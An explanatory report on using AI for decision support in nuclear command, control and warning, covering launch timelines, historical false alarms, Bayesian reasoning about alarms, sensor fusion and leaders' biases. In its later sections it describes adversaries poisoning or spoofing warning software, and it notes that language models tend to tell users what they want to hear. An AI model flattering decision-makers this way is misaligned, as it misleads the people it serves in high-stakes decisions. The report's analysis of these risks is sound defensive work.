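# AI decision support and the prevention of nuclear war

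## How a decision to use nuclear weapons is made, and how it has nearly gone wrong

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, sensors, computers and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders to its forces. Computers have sorted radar data in the American system since the 1950s. Current proposals would add artificial intelligence (AI) for decision support, meaning software that gathers, assesses or presents information and options while a person decides. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests that AI could improve how warning data is processed, checked and presented. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) returns to an argument the pair first made in 2024, that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. The balance between them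 depends first on what a leader has to decide, how fast, and on what evidence.

Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, which releases budgets, testimony and a fair number of declassified documents. Its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

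### Who can give the order

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this "sole authority" to Harry Truman's decisions in August 1945 and a 1948 National Security Council paper, and finds that it rests largely on policy tradition. John F. Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister in 1962 that the president held this power because of history rather than logic. No adviser, general or member of Congress can veto the president's order. Officers must refuse an unlawful order, but the Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal.

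Knight-Boyle uses the political scientist Peter Feaver's distinction between two situations. In the first, the military wakes the president because sensors have picked up what looks like an attack, and there are only minutes to respond. In the second, the president wakes the military because a crisis or a regional war has made nuclear use seem necessary. Such an order could be lawful, since the United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. But because no missile is in the air, the officers who receive the call have time to ask questions and bring in advisers.

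Russia also gives the decision to its president. Public accounts describe three linked briefcases, held by the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, but outsiders do not know whether an order needs more than one of them. Russia also inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, designed to pass launch orders to the missile force if an attack destroyed the leadership. Accounts differ on how much of it runs without people. In China, the top leaders of the Communist Party hold the authority and act through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. China has pledged since 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first, though the US Defense Department believes it is building the satellites and radars for a faster response. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, point out that China can adopt new technology sooner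 because its system is simpler and has little Cold War hardware to replace.

### From detection to launch

Early warning uses satellites and radar to detect and assess a possible missile attack. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, wrote an instruction for it in 2011 and later released a redacted copy. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes the three tasks the instruction defines. Detection is distinguishing a launch from a background that includes the aurora and solar glare. Discrimination is separating launches that threaten the United States or its allies from those that do not. Notification is passing the result to the command centres. According to the instruction, the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

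The main protection against false reports of an attack on North America is a rule called dual phenomenology, which calls for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, normally infrared satellites and ground radar. Commanders in a regional war use a looser standard, preferring a fast report to an unambiguous one because short-range missiles arrive so quickly. Hayes worries that a regional error could now spread rapidly through the warning system, which has become more centralised.

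Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman missile launch officer, reconstructed the whole sequence for an attack by Russian land-based missiles. The times below come from his *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019).

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust and sends the data to the command centres |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
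| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the strike options, and recommends one |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight; teams confirm the attack and refine the predicted targets |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order and proves identity with a code; the Pentagon war room transmits the order |
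| 20–22 | Launch crews authenticate the order |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire |

On these figures, the president has about seven minutes to decide after the briefing. The Congressional Research Service, citing outside analysts, puts the time at less than ten. The president is briefed on strike options at minute nine or ten. The radars, which are the second independent source of warning, start to detect the missiles only after that, when the president is already considering a response. Knight-Boyle warns that a president under this pressure might order a launch before the radars have provided any information.

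A missile from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in about 15 minutes. The steps after the decision would take as long as in Blair's timeline, which allows ten minutes from the order at minute 17 to the last missile leaving its silo at minute 27. The order would therefore have to come around minute five, one minute after the first confidence report, which leaves almost no time to decide. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, identifies an attack on the national leadership as the most worrying case for decision time.

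The decision is rushed because some weapons and command posts cannot be hidden. In the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair lists silo-based missiles, bombers in their normal peacetime posture and the command system as acutely vulnerable. Launch on warning, which means firing missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands, is a response to that vulnerability. An article in War on the Rocks dates the American launch-on-warning posture to 1979. Officials usually call it "launch under attack", but Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, uses that phrase only for a launch after the first explosions. Hays adds that Washington deliberately keeps its intention ambiguous.

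Submarines at sea do not face the same deadline. In Blair's timeline, they begin firing several minutes after the first Russian warheads land. They are the core of the American second-strike force, the weapons that can survive an attack and strike back, and the main reason to think a president could wait without losing the ability to retaliate. People inside the establishment, as well as outside it, have questioned launching on warning. The National Security Archive (2019) records that Fred Iklé, a former head of the US arms control agency, attacked the idea in the press. It also quotes a speech in which George W. Bush, as a candidate in 2000, called the quick-launch capability an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation".

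Chambers and colleagues disagree. They argue that a visible ability to respond at once complicates an attacker's planning and so strengthens deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would outweigh the attacker's gains. They add that a president can always decline to fire. They would keep the option and relieve the pressure in other ways, including survivable forces, rehearsed advisers, earlier warning and better tools for presenting information to the president, which are a form of decision support. The case for decision support does not depend on who is right about launch on warning, because somebody may have to decide within those minutes as long as the option exists.

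### Four routes to nuclear war

A false warning could start a war if leaders responded to an attack that was not happening. Better information is most clearly useful against this danger, because whether missiles are in flight is a question of fact that more or better sensors can help answer in time.

Leaders could also misread an adversary who had not launched nuclear weapons, mistaking an exercise for preparations to attack or a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one. Knight-Boyle notes that when a missile can carry either kind of warhead, warning systems cannot detect whether the one on board is nuclear. Saltini and colleagues describe a related problem known as entanglement. The same satellites, command posts and aircraft often serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack on one force may look like an attack on the other. To avoid these mistakes, leaders need to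 know what the other government fears and intends as well as where its weapons are, but sensors provide little information about fears and intentions.

A government may also start a nuclear war deliberately, for instance because it is losing a conventional one. Better information could correct a leader's estimate of what a strike would achieve, or reveal an alternative that the staff had overlooked, but it cannot make a leader want to avoid war. It could even make a first strike more tempting if it showed where the other side's weapons were.

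Unauthorised use, a launch without a valid order, depends least on what leaders know. Coded locks, sealed authentication cards and rules that require two people to act together guard against it, and Knight-Boyle rates the chance of such a launch as extremely low. These safeguards do not ensure that officers who refuse an order can stop a launch. Each squadron of 50 American land-based missiles has five launch crews of two officers, and two crews can fire the missiles even if the other six officers refuse. Unauthorised use also includes transmission mistakes, such as an exercise Blair knew of in which STRATCOM sent out a practice launch order as a real one. Software that checks messages for anomalies might catch such an error, though Hays cautions that automation near the final steps could also remove deliberate delays.

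### Five near misses

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers trapped the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. Its batteries were failing, it had no contact with Moscow, and its instruments registered only explosions near the hull. The United States had sent Moscow a description of these signals, which apparently never reached the submarine. According to Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo readied. Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced.

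In the popular version, three officers also voted, and only Arkhipov said no. This version rests on Orlov's memory, and other Soviet submariners have disputed it. In Arkhipov's own account, the dangerous moment came after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead with searchlights on and fired past the hull. He thought a captain who dived at once would never have found out that the aircraft were not firing at him.

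On 9 November 1979, data from a training scenario entered the live warning system, and screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning headquarters, and at three other command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no launches. According to a memorandum from the defence secretary to President Carter, cited by Hays, officers held a conference to assess the threat but never moved to the next stage, a missile attack conference. Many retellings add that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning reporting 2,200 incoming missiles. But the November alarm came in mid-morning, so the call, if it happened as he described, fits June 1980 better.

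Early on 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, then some 200, then none, while the Pentagon's displays gave different numbers. Bomber crews started their engines. The duty officers treated the reports as an error because NORAD's own sensors had detected nothing and the totals changed in ways they would not in a real attack. Engineers traced the false reports to a faulty 46-cent chip that put twos in place of zeros in routine test messages. The system's design was more to blame than the chip, because the test messages had the same form as real warnings and nothing in the link checked adequately for corruption. The fault came back three days later. In the counts Hayes reproduces from this period, only six events led to a threat assessment conference, compared with a far larger number of routine ones.

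Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled the launch of one American missile and then of four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre near Moscow, knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable, and he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles. Colleagues watching the optical image could see no exhaust plume. Ground radar had detected nothing either, but it could not have detected missiles at that stage. Petrov reported a false alarm, though he said years later that he had thought the odds of the alarm being real were about even. Investigators attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high cloud.

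Petrov's report of a false alarm mattered because it kept the warning from going up the chain of command with an officer's endorsement at a very tense time. Popular accounts that he prevented a nuclear war single-handed probably overstate his role. He had no authority to launch, and specialists on Soviet forces, including Pavel Podvig, doubt that Moscow would have fired on satellite data without confirmation from radar.

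On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar on the Kola peninsula tracked a Norwegian and American research rocket launched to study the northern lights. The rocket rose from the direction of the Norwegian Sea and shed its stages much like an American submarine-launched missile. Norway had notified Moscow weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew. The alert went as far as President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Within minutes, the track showed that the rocket would come down well away from Russia, and relations with Washington gave little reason to expect an attack. Accounts of how close Russia came to launching rely heavily on Yeltsin's remark the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. Some specialists think the remark was bravado and doubt that anyone seriously considered a launch.

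In 1979 and 1980, independent sensors showed that the alarms were false, and in 1995 a few more minutes of tracking did. Petrov expected a real attack to involve many missiles, an assumption that would have misled him if the United States had opened with a handful aimed at the Soviet leadership. The five cases therefore give some support to those who want people in charge, but they cannot show how reliable those people are, because the list would not exist if any of the cases had ended badly.

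### AI in nuclear command

AI covers programs that work in quite different ways. The oldest kind follows rules that engineers write by hand, such as raising an alarm if a source is bright enough for long enough and moves like a rocket. Hays finds such automation throughout the history of American warning systems, from SAGE, the air-defence network of the 1950s, to the satellites of the 1970s that detected missile plumes by their infrared signature. An engineer can read and correct such a rule, but it covers only what its author foresaw. The designers of Petrov's satellites had evidently not allowed for sunlight on clouds at that angle.

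A trained classifier learns its rule from examples. Engineers give it thousands of labeled images or tracks, and it adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017, used classifiers to find objects in surveillance imagery, and the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories from clutter. A classifier can detect patterns that no engineer could write down. For nuclear warning, it has to learn from test launches and simulations because there are no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack. Because real attacks are so rare, even an accurate classifier doesn't establish how likely a given alarm is to be real.

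Large language models are AI systems, trained on text, that answer questions and write assessments. Unlike the two older kinds, they can draw on an intelligence report, a treaty and a sensor log in the same reply. They are the kind that might brief an adviser or propose options. Their answers are fluent whether the evidence for them is strong or weak, and people under pressure may accept them despite conflicting evidence, a tendency known as automation bias.

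The rebuilding of American NC3 creates an opening for all three. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that sustaining and modernising the system would cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. The money goes to new warning satellites, ground software, communications and airborne command posts, and much of the work replaces analogue equipment with digital. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told Congress in 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and would keep a human "in the loop". Saltini and colleagues expect the main uses to be in warning and decision support, followed by updating target lists.

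There is less evidence of actual use. Agahi describes present warning systems as semi-automated. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the integration of advanced AI has already begun, and they point to work by OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop language models. OpenAI has an arrangement for researchers at the three American nuclear weapons laboratories to test its models. Anthropic has done classified work with the agency that oversees those laboratories to evaluate what Anthropic's models can do in the nuclear domain and what risks they pose. Neither arrangement shows that a language model is part of the warning or launch chain. Other projects are less directly related to decisions about nuclear use. For example, the Air Force wants a single AI interface for Minuteman maintenance data now scattered over about 60 systems, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants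 AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles*.

A less visible change, in the satellites used for warning, may matter sooner. Hays explains that nuclear warning systems must pass a strict military certification meant to ensure that they perform exactly as intended, even under attack. New networks of many cheaper satellites, some of them commercial, are arriving before anyone has worked out how to certify them. Software will have to combine their data with data from the older satellites, and somebody must decide how much weight to give the less reliable source before an officer alerts the president. Very little is public about Russian and Chinese plans for AI in these functions.

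Nuclear-armed states held about 12,200 warheads in January 2025, including retired ones, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates. Russia and the United States had nearly nine-tenths of them, and China had at least 600. Roughly 2,100 warheads were kept on high alert on ballistic missiles. The New START treaty of 2010 limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. By then, the inspections and data exchanges that had given each side some knowledge of the other's forces before any alarm had already stopped. Since the treaty expired, Congress has debated less formal measures to reduce the risk of accidental or inadvertent use, such as crisis hotlines and advance notice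 of missile launches (Congressional Research Service, *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

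## Checking whether a warning of attack is real

The clearest use for software is at the start of a nuclear crisis, when officers must find out whether missiles are really in flight. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) describes how AI could help. It could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with recordings of known missiles, and a poor match would give officers a reason to doubt the alarm. It could analyze tracks (series of positions that a sensor links together as one moving object) to distinguish missiles from decoys, natural phenomena and noise. It could also combine satellite and radar data with other intelligence (sensor fusion) and look for patterns of error that suggest a sensor is failing.

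Agahi thinks the last use is especially valuable because technical failures caused several past false alarms. AI would easily have caught the faulty chip of 1980, although an ordinary error check would have caught it too. Hruby and Miller's suggestion that a well-trained system might tell a nuclear warhead from a conventional one is less convincing, because some missiles can carry either.

Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) also raises the hope that faster analysis would give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. On Blair's timeline, the warning teams report three minutes after the satellite detects the launch, so faster software could save at most three minutes. Ground radars can't detect the missiles until they rise above the radars' horizon, and software can't shorten that delay. New satellites that track a missile through its whole flight could provide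 a second source sooner, and Hruby and Miller expect such networks to produce more data than people could process in time.

### What developers have announced and what they have shown

The best-documented project is a filter for false missile tracks, which Northrop Grumman has been developing for the US Space Force. Sodders (2023) reports in *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events each month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. That implies about five real missiles a month, none of which has so far been part of a nuclear attack. The software classifies each track as real or false using dozens of features, including motion, speed and altitude.

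In a proof-of-concept study with more than 100,000 recorded tracks, the developers found that they could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding a real event. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems*, an undated company page, calls the software a concept and puts the reduction at 70%. An 80% reduction would leave crews with about 1,300 false tracks a month instead of nearly 6,500. The study does not firmly establish that the software would keep every real missile. If the study had the everyday mix of tracks, only about 80 were real, and a filter that loses one real missile in 50 would still keep all 80 about one time in five.

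The Space Force planned to accept the software for operations by early 2025. It does not appear to have announced that crews now use it, and Agahi, writing in November 2026, still says the benefits depend on its success. Accounts differ on what the software would do with a track it rejects. Sodders says operators would see fewer false events. John Stengel, a Northrop director, told C4ISRNET in 2024 that the system would mark a track as doubtful and still show it to the operator. Hiding rejected tracks would save more work, but nobody would notice if the software rejected a real missile.

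*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that missile warning systems already rely on rule-based AI to identify launches and trajectories, and that human operators then validate the results. NORAD also has a sensor fusion tool called Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors previously held in separate systems. Mishra and Reiner report that it helps operators assess threats faster, but they give no figures for its accuracy.

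Satellite warning is changing as well. In September 2025 a warning squadron in Colorado accepted new data-processing software, part of a ground system called FORGE. Space Operations Command says the software is faster, more accurate and more resistant to cyberattack. Sodders writes in *Sense, Make Sense, Win* that the aim is to gather and combine data from every possible source in orbit and on the ground, including both old and new satellites.

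In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, invited companies to propose AI software that would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated account of space and missile threats. The project, called the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, requires the software to display results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The software must provide confidence scores, show its reasoning and record where the data came from. It must also support both "automated workflows", in which alerts pass from machine to machine, and workflows that keep an analyst involved.

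Proposals were due on 24 September, so these are requirements for software that does not yet exist in that form. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, discusses it in the context of missile defence, where operators must quickly decide how to use scarce interceptors. A false track there may waste an interceptor. If the same alert reached a president considering retaliation, a mistake could be far more serious, and a confidence level suitable for missile defence may be much too low for that decision.

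### How much one alarm proves

A sensor can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it reports a nuclear attack. The reason is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an event after new evidence has arrived. It starts from a prior, the probability before the evidence. In its simplest form, it uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds of attack after an alarm = odds before the alarm × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

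Suppose, for illustration, that the chance that an attack is under way on an ordinary day is one in a million. A sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one in 10,000 days without an attack. Nobody has measured these numbers for a real warning system. Over 100 million days, there would be about 100 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms would be real, so one alarm means about a 1% chance of attack.

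A second sensor with the same rates, and with errors independent of the first's, would confirm 98 of the 99 detected attacks and repeat about one of the 10,000 false alarms. When both sensors report an attack, there is therefore about a 99% chance that it is real. This is the arithmetic behind dual phenomenology, which uses sensors that work on two different physical principles.

The second sensor adds much less if its errors are linked to the first one's. Suppose it also gives a false alarm half the time when the first sensor does. It would then confirm 98 real attacks and about 5,000 false alarms, so two alarms would mean only about a 2% chance of attack. An officer looking at the two screens could not tell whether the sensors' errors were linked.

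| Situation | Evidence | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day (prior of one in a million) | One alarm | About 1% |
| Ordinary day | Two alarms, independent errors | About 99% |
| Ordinary day | Two alarms, second sensor repeats half the first one's false alarms | About 2% |
| Crisis (prior of 1%) | One alarm | About 99% |
| Crisis (prior of 1%) | One alarm, while an independent second sensor detects nothing | About 50% |

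In the crisis cases, only the prior probability of an attack has changed, from one in a million to one in a hundred. The sensors are as good as before. The change raises the odds of an attack about 10,000 times, slightly more than the alarm does, since 99% divided by one in 10,000 is 9,900. Political judgement therefore affects the conclusion about as much as the sensors do. A leader who wrongly believed that the other side was close to attacking would think an alarm was 99% likely to be real when the true figure was 1%, even if every instrument worked as designed. Agahi makes the same point without the arithmetic: AI may be good at detecting launches and still lack the political and military context that shows whether a launch is a threat.

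If software removed 80% of this imaginary sensor's false alarms without missing any more attacks, the chance that a single alarm on an ordinary day meant a real attack would rise only from 1% to about 5%. Adding an independent second sensor would help far more.

The last row of the table assumes that the second sensor could have detected the missiles. When Petrov made his report, Soviet radar could not yet have done so, so the lack of a radar detection was not evidence for or against an attack. A display that showed only "no radar detection" would not distinguish this case from one in which radar could have detected missiles but found none.

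### How fusion can destroy independence

A program that processes both satellite and radar data can make the two sources less independent. Most simply, a fault in the program can affect both sets of data. Training can also link them, even if the program has no fault. Suppose the software has learned from past launches that a radar return soon after a satellite alarm is usually a missile. After a false satellite alarm, it will be more likely to interpret radar noise as a missile. The display will then show two confirmations, even though the satellite's error influenced the radar reading.

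Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that when training data entered the American warning system in 1979, an AI combining all the sensor information would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains everything the sensors would report in a real one. In Lin's view, only someone able to look outside the sensor data could have recognised the mistake. This is true of an AI that received its data after the point where the exercise data entered. But the officers in 1979 recognised the false alarm by checking the satellites and radars directly, and an AI connected to those sensors could in principle have done the same. Where the software sits in the warning system, and whether people can bypass it, may matter more than how capable it is.

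Fusion can pick out a weak signal that neither sensor would report alone, and it may be unavoidable for some new weapons. Hypersonic missiles fly lower than ballistic ones and manoeuvre, and ground radars detect them later in their flight. Hruby and Miller suggest that a future system might still rely on two physical principles by using different kinds of sensor in space. Engineers could also include the chance of shared errors in the calculation, so that two linked alarms counted for little more than one. But they would need to know how often the sensors fail together, and such failures are too rare to estimate well.

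Another temptation is to use AI to warn leaders sooner. Hruby and Miller describe a system that could alert leaders to a launch before other sensors had confirmed it, if satellites had already observed preparations at the launch site. Leaders would gain several minutes and could change course if the confirmation never arrived. But a large exercise also involves preparations, and the president would begin deliberating based on one sensor and an interpretation of some images.

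China may face a worse version of this problem. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, the Jamestown Foundation judges that China's warning system probably lacks the safeguard of checking a warning with sensors that work on two different physical principles. Chinese specialists are interested in fusing data from different sensors and optimistic that AI can recognise false alarms, which could make such a safeguard harder to establish. The foundation expects Beijing to prefer technical remedies to political or regulatory ones that might slow its response to an attack.

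### Scarce data, unfamiliar conditions and deception

The lack of real nuclear attacks to learn from matters more for some tasks than for others. A program that recognises rocket plumes can learn from real launches, because states test missiles and fire conventional ones in wars. Northrop trained its filter on archived satellite data. But there are no recordings of hundreds of missiles launched at once, or of a surprise strike by a few, and there is little data on hypersonic missiles or failures of the warning system itself. Hruby and Miller expect engineers to fill these gaps with simulated data, but caution that it is no substitute for large amounts of real data. A simulation is based on what its designers think an attack would look like, and a sensible enemy would try to attack differently.

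Unfamiliar conditions are a problem even for the well-documented tasks. In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, Saltini (2025) warns that image-recognition models can detect objects that are not there, and that a warning system could similarly mistake a stray signal for a missile or miss a real one. The people checking the result may be unable to find out how the model reached it. Stengel answers that Northrop will add new foreign weapons to the training data as they appear, but this works only for weapons that someone has already observed, not for an unknown weapon or an odd reflection.

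The Space Force has retired its last two Defense Support Program satellites, a 1970s design, and is preparing to field a new warning network (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). Stengel expects more sensitive sensors to produce more false tracks. A filter trained on the old satellites' errors will need examples from the new ones before anyone knows how well it handles their errors.

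Deception is harder to guard against because someone causes the errors on purpose. An attacker could "poison" a system by slipping misleading examples into its training data, or "spoof" a finished system with inputs designed to fool it. Hruby and Miller consider that a state planning an attack might try to hide its launch, and that a third party might fake signals of an attack as a diversion. The second case is worse for preventing nuclear war. Independent channels make faking an attack harder, because the third party has to produce a false plume and a false radar track that agree in time and place. But if one program reads both feeds, corrupting that program may be enough.

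Hruby and Miller recommend testing the software against poisoning and spoofing before anyone uses it, and continuing to test it afterwards. In 2021 they found that test procedures were not good enough for this purpose and that people could not properly understand the systems. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon's Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*, the Defense Innovation Unit plans to demonstrate cheap commercial sensors in orbit within two years, and wants them to distinguish decoys from real missiles. A new sensor with its own processing would add independent evidence, but much of that benefit would be lost if its data went only into the common fusion program.

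### False confidence from upstream

These objections all concern software inside the warning system, but Shanahan (2025), a retired lieutenant general who led Project Maven, is more worried about software outside it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he points out that a nuclear decision draws on conventional sensors, intelligence reports and ordinary military networks, and that AI is spreading through all of them. Each use may look harmless on its own, but together they may give leaders more confidence in their picture of events than the evidence justifies, and the leaders may not know that AI helped to produce that picture.

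Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that three intelligence reports suggest an adversary is preparing to attack, and that each would multiply the odds of an attack by ten. If the reports are independent, they raise a prior of one in a million to about one in a thousand, and a single alarm from the sensor described above then means about a 91% chance of attack. If all three depend on one AI program's reading of the same satellite image, they should count as one report, and the same alarm means about a 9% chance. The sensor is equally reliable in both cases, and a second independent sensor would still help, but a leader short of time might feel no need to wait for it.

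Intelligence analysts knew this problem as circular reporting long before AI, and Shanahan accepts that some of the effects may differ little from those of earlier technology. AI makes the repetition harder to notice because several agencies may use the same model, and a language model can reword one source so that it reads like several. Shanahan also expects adversaries to use faked recordings of leaders and tailored disinformation to distort the indicators that officials watch in a crisis. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* likewise concludes that military AI can influence nuclear escalation from outside the nuclear systems.

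Shanahan argues from how the systems connect, and he gives no example of a nuclear warning that went wrong in this way. In September 2025 he judged language models too brittle for intelligence analysis in support of nuclear decisions, and models have improved a great deal since. Better models would make fewer mistakes in reading an image, but three reports could still rely on the same image.

### Choices for designers

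The designers generally reply that a person still makes the decision. Stengel said he had "never heard of replacing the human in these scenarios". This reply is convincing only if that person has something to check the software against, and several design choices follow from this requirement.

At least one channel from sensor to officer should contain no machine learning and bypass the fusion program. AI could still help within the other channels, and an officer could compare the results. Saltini similarly finds AI most useful in narrow functions with redundancy and human oversight built in. A separate channel need not be primitive. Combat Forces Command has accepted a long-range radar in Alaska for missile warning, and says the radar tells lethal objects from harmless ones with proven missile-defence algorithms. Keeping such a channel separate costs money, and it will sometimes miss a faint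 signal that fusion would have found.

A false-track filter should mark doubtful tracks and leave them where operators can find them, as Stengel described. This saves less labour, but crews could recover part of the saving by moving the doubtful tracks to a second list and regularly checking a sample. How much a missed warning would matter depends on the state's forces. A country with missile submarines at sea can survive the loss of a few minutes' warning. Hruby and Miller cite studies that find Chinese concern about missing an attack, and a government with this concern may set its filter to let more false alarms through.

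The display should keep the sensor evidence separate from the political assessment. The Defense Innovation Unit wants to combine intelligence reports with sensor data and attach a confidence score to each alert. If that score already reflects the tension of a crisis, a president who also takes the tension into account will count it twice. A score of 95% may also mean only that the object is probably a missile, not that a nuclear attack is 95% likely. It would be safer to show how strongly each sensor supports the warning, which sensors were in a position to detect the missile but did not, which cannot detect it yet, and which reports share a source. The record of data sources that the unit requires would make part of this possible.

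Lin's criteria for lower-risk uses, which can help decide where to begin, favour tasks where mistakes have small consequences, people have time to review the output, the results are easy to judge, and operators can isolate the software if it fails. Software that looks for failing sensors during routine operation meets most of these criteria, because a technician can test the sensor to see whether the software was right. A program that combines every data feed during an attack meets hardly any. For AI used earlier in the process, Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and governments to map, before a crisis begins, where AI could influence a nuclear decision. Without such a record, an officer with a few minutes to check a warning could not tell whether two reports that agree come from the same source.

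## Understanding the adversary and correcting leaders' biases

In most nuclear crises no missile is in flight, and the main question is what the other government intends. Leaders have to infer this from speeches, troop movements and private messages that fit more than one explanation, and they tend to make the same few mistakes. The strongest case for AI decision support is that it might catch some of these mistakes, and it could often have hours or days to do so instead of the few minutes a president has after a warning of attack.

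### How leaders misread an opponent

*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop held by the European Leadership Network, a security policy group. At the workshop, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers identified seven biases that matter in a nuclear crisis.

Worst-case thinking means acting on the most dangerous explanation because failing to respond to a real attack seems unforgivable. It often goes with what psychologists call inherent bad faith, the assumption that the adversary is always hostile and deceptive. Before the simulation began, many participants assumed that any conciliatory signal would be a trick. A leader who reads both threats and concessions as signs of hostility can't learn from either. Participants also tended to see their own side's mobilisation as defensive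 and the other side's as a provocation, a bias described in the report as "peaceful defensive images".

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a first estimate when new evidence arrives. Participants described much the same effect when they discussed perceptual bias, although anchoring is not one of the seven. People fill gaps in the evidence with what they expect, then dismiss other explanations because these would complicate a decision already under way.

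Interpersonal bias includes groupthink, in which members of a group keep their doubts to themselves to preserve agreement. Participants said that confident speakers often shaped decisions more than the data did, and that reopening a provisional consensus carried a social penalty. Overconfidence took the form of quiet trust in doctrine, procedures and warning systems. The last of the seven, the illusion of control, is the belief that leaders can raise and lower tension in exact steps.

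Each group played the same crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology, and the second added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. In the third, software also flagged points where bias might affect the decision, without recommending anything. This design can't show whether the warnings worked, because the groups had already played the crisis twice by the third round. The report also relies on participants' reflections rather than measured results.

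Participants tended to accept AI output that agreed with them and set aside output that did not. This is a serious problem for a tool meant to correct bias, because such a tool is most needed when it disagrees with its users. Pogrebna and Paul conclude that AI is a "bias modulator" that can strengthen or weaken a bias depending on how people use it.

### Rival readings of the adversary's motives

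International relations scholars Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argued in a 2024 article that AI should complement leaders in a nuclear crisis rather than replace them. Their argument builds on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another, whose response then seems to confirm the first state's fears. Leaders need what they call security dilemma sensibility. A policy brief in a collection edited by Erskine (2025), *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, defines this as being open to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear, and recognising that one's own actions may have helped cause that fear.

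AI could help by searching historical and current data for patterns that analysts miss, and by setting out several motives that would explain the same behaviour. A leader convinced that an adversary is preparing to attack would also have to consider that the adversary might expect to be attacked. A program might raise an unwelcome explanation more easily than a junior official could, because it has no career to protect. But that advantage is lost if the program tells users what they want to hear, and Johnson (2026), in *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, warns that language models tend to do this.

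AI cannot experience fear, trust or any other emotion that influences human decisions, according to Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, the press summary of Holmes and Wheeler's article. Their brief adds that AI cannot replace the trust that leaders build face to face, and that relying on it too heavily could depersonalise diplomacy. Leaders need this trust because one who makes a concession has to believe that the other will keep a promise, and a list of motives does not create that belief. Holmes and Wheeler support their case with thought experiments about past crises, which show how AI might help but not how often it would.

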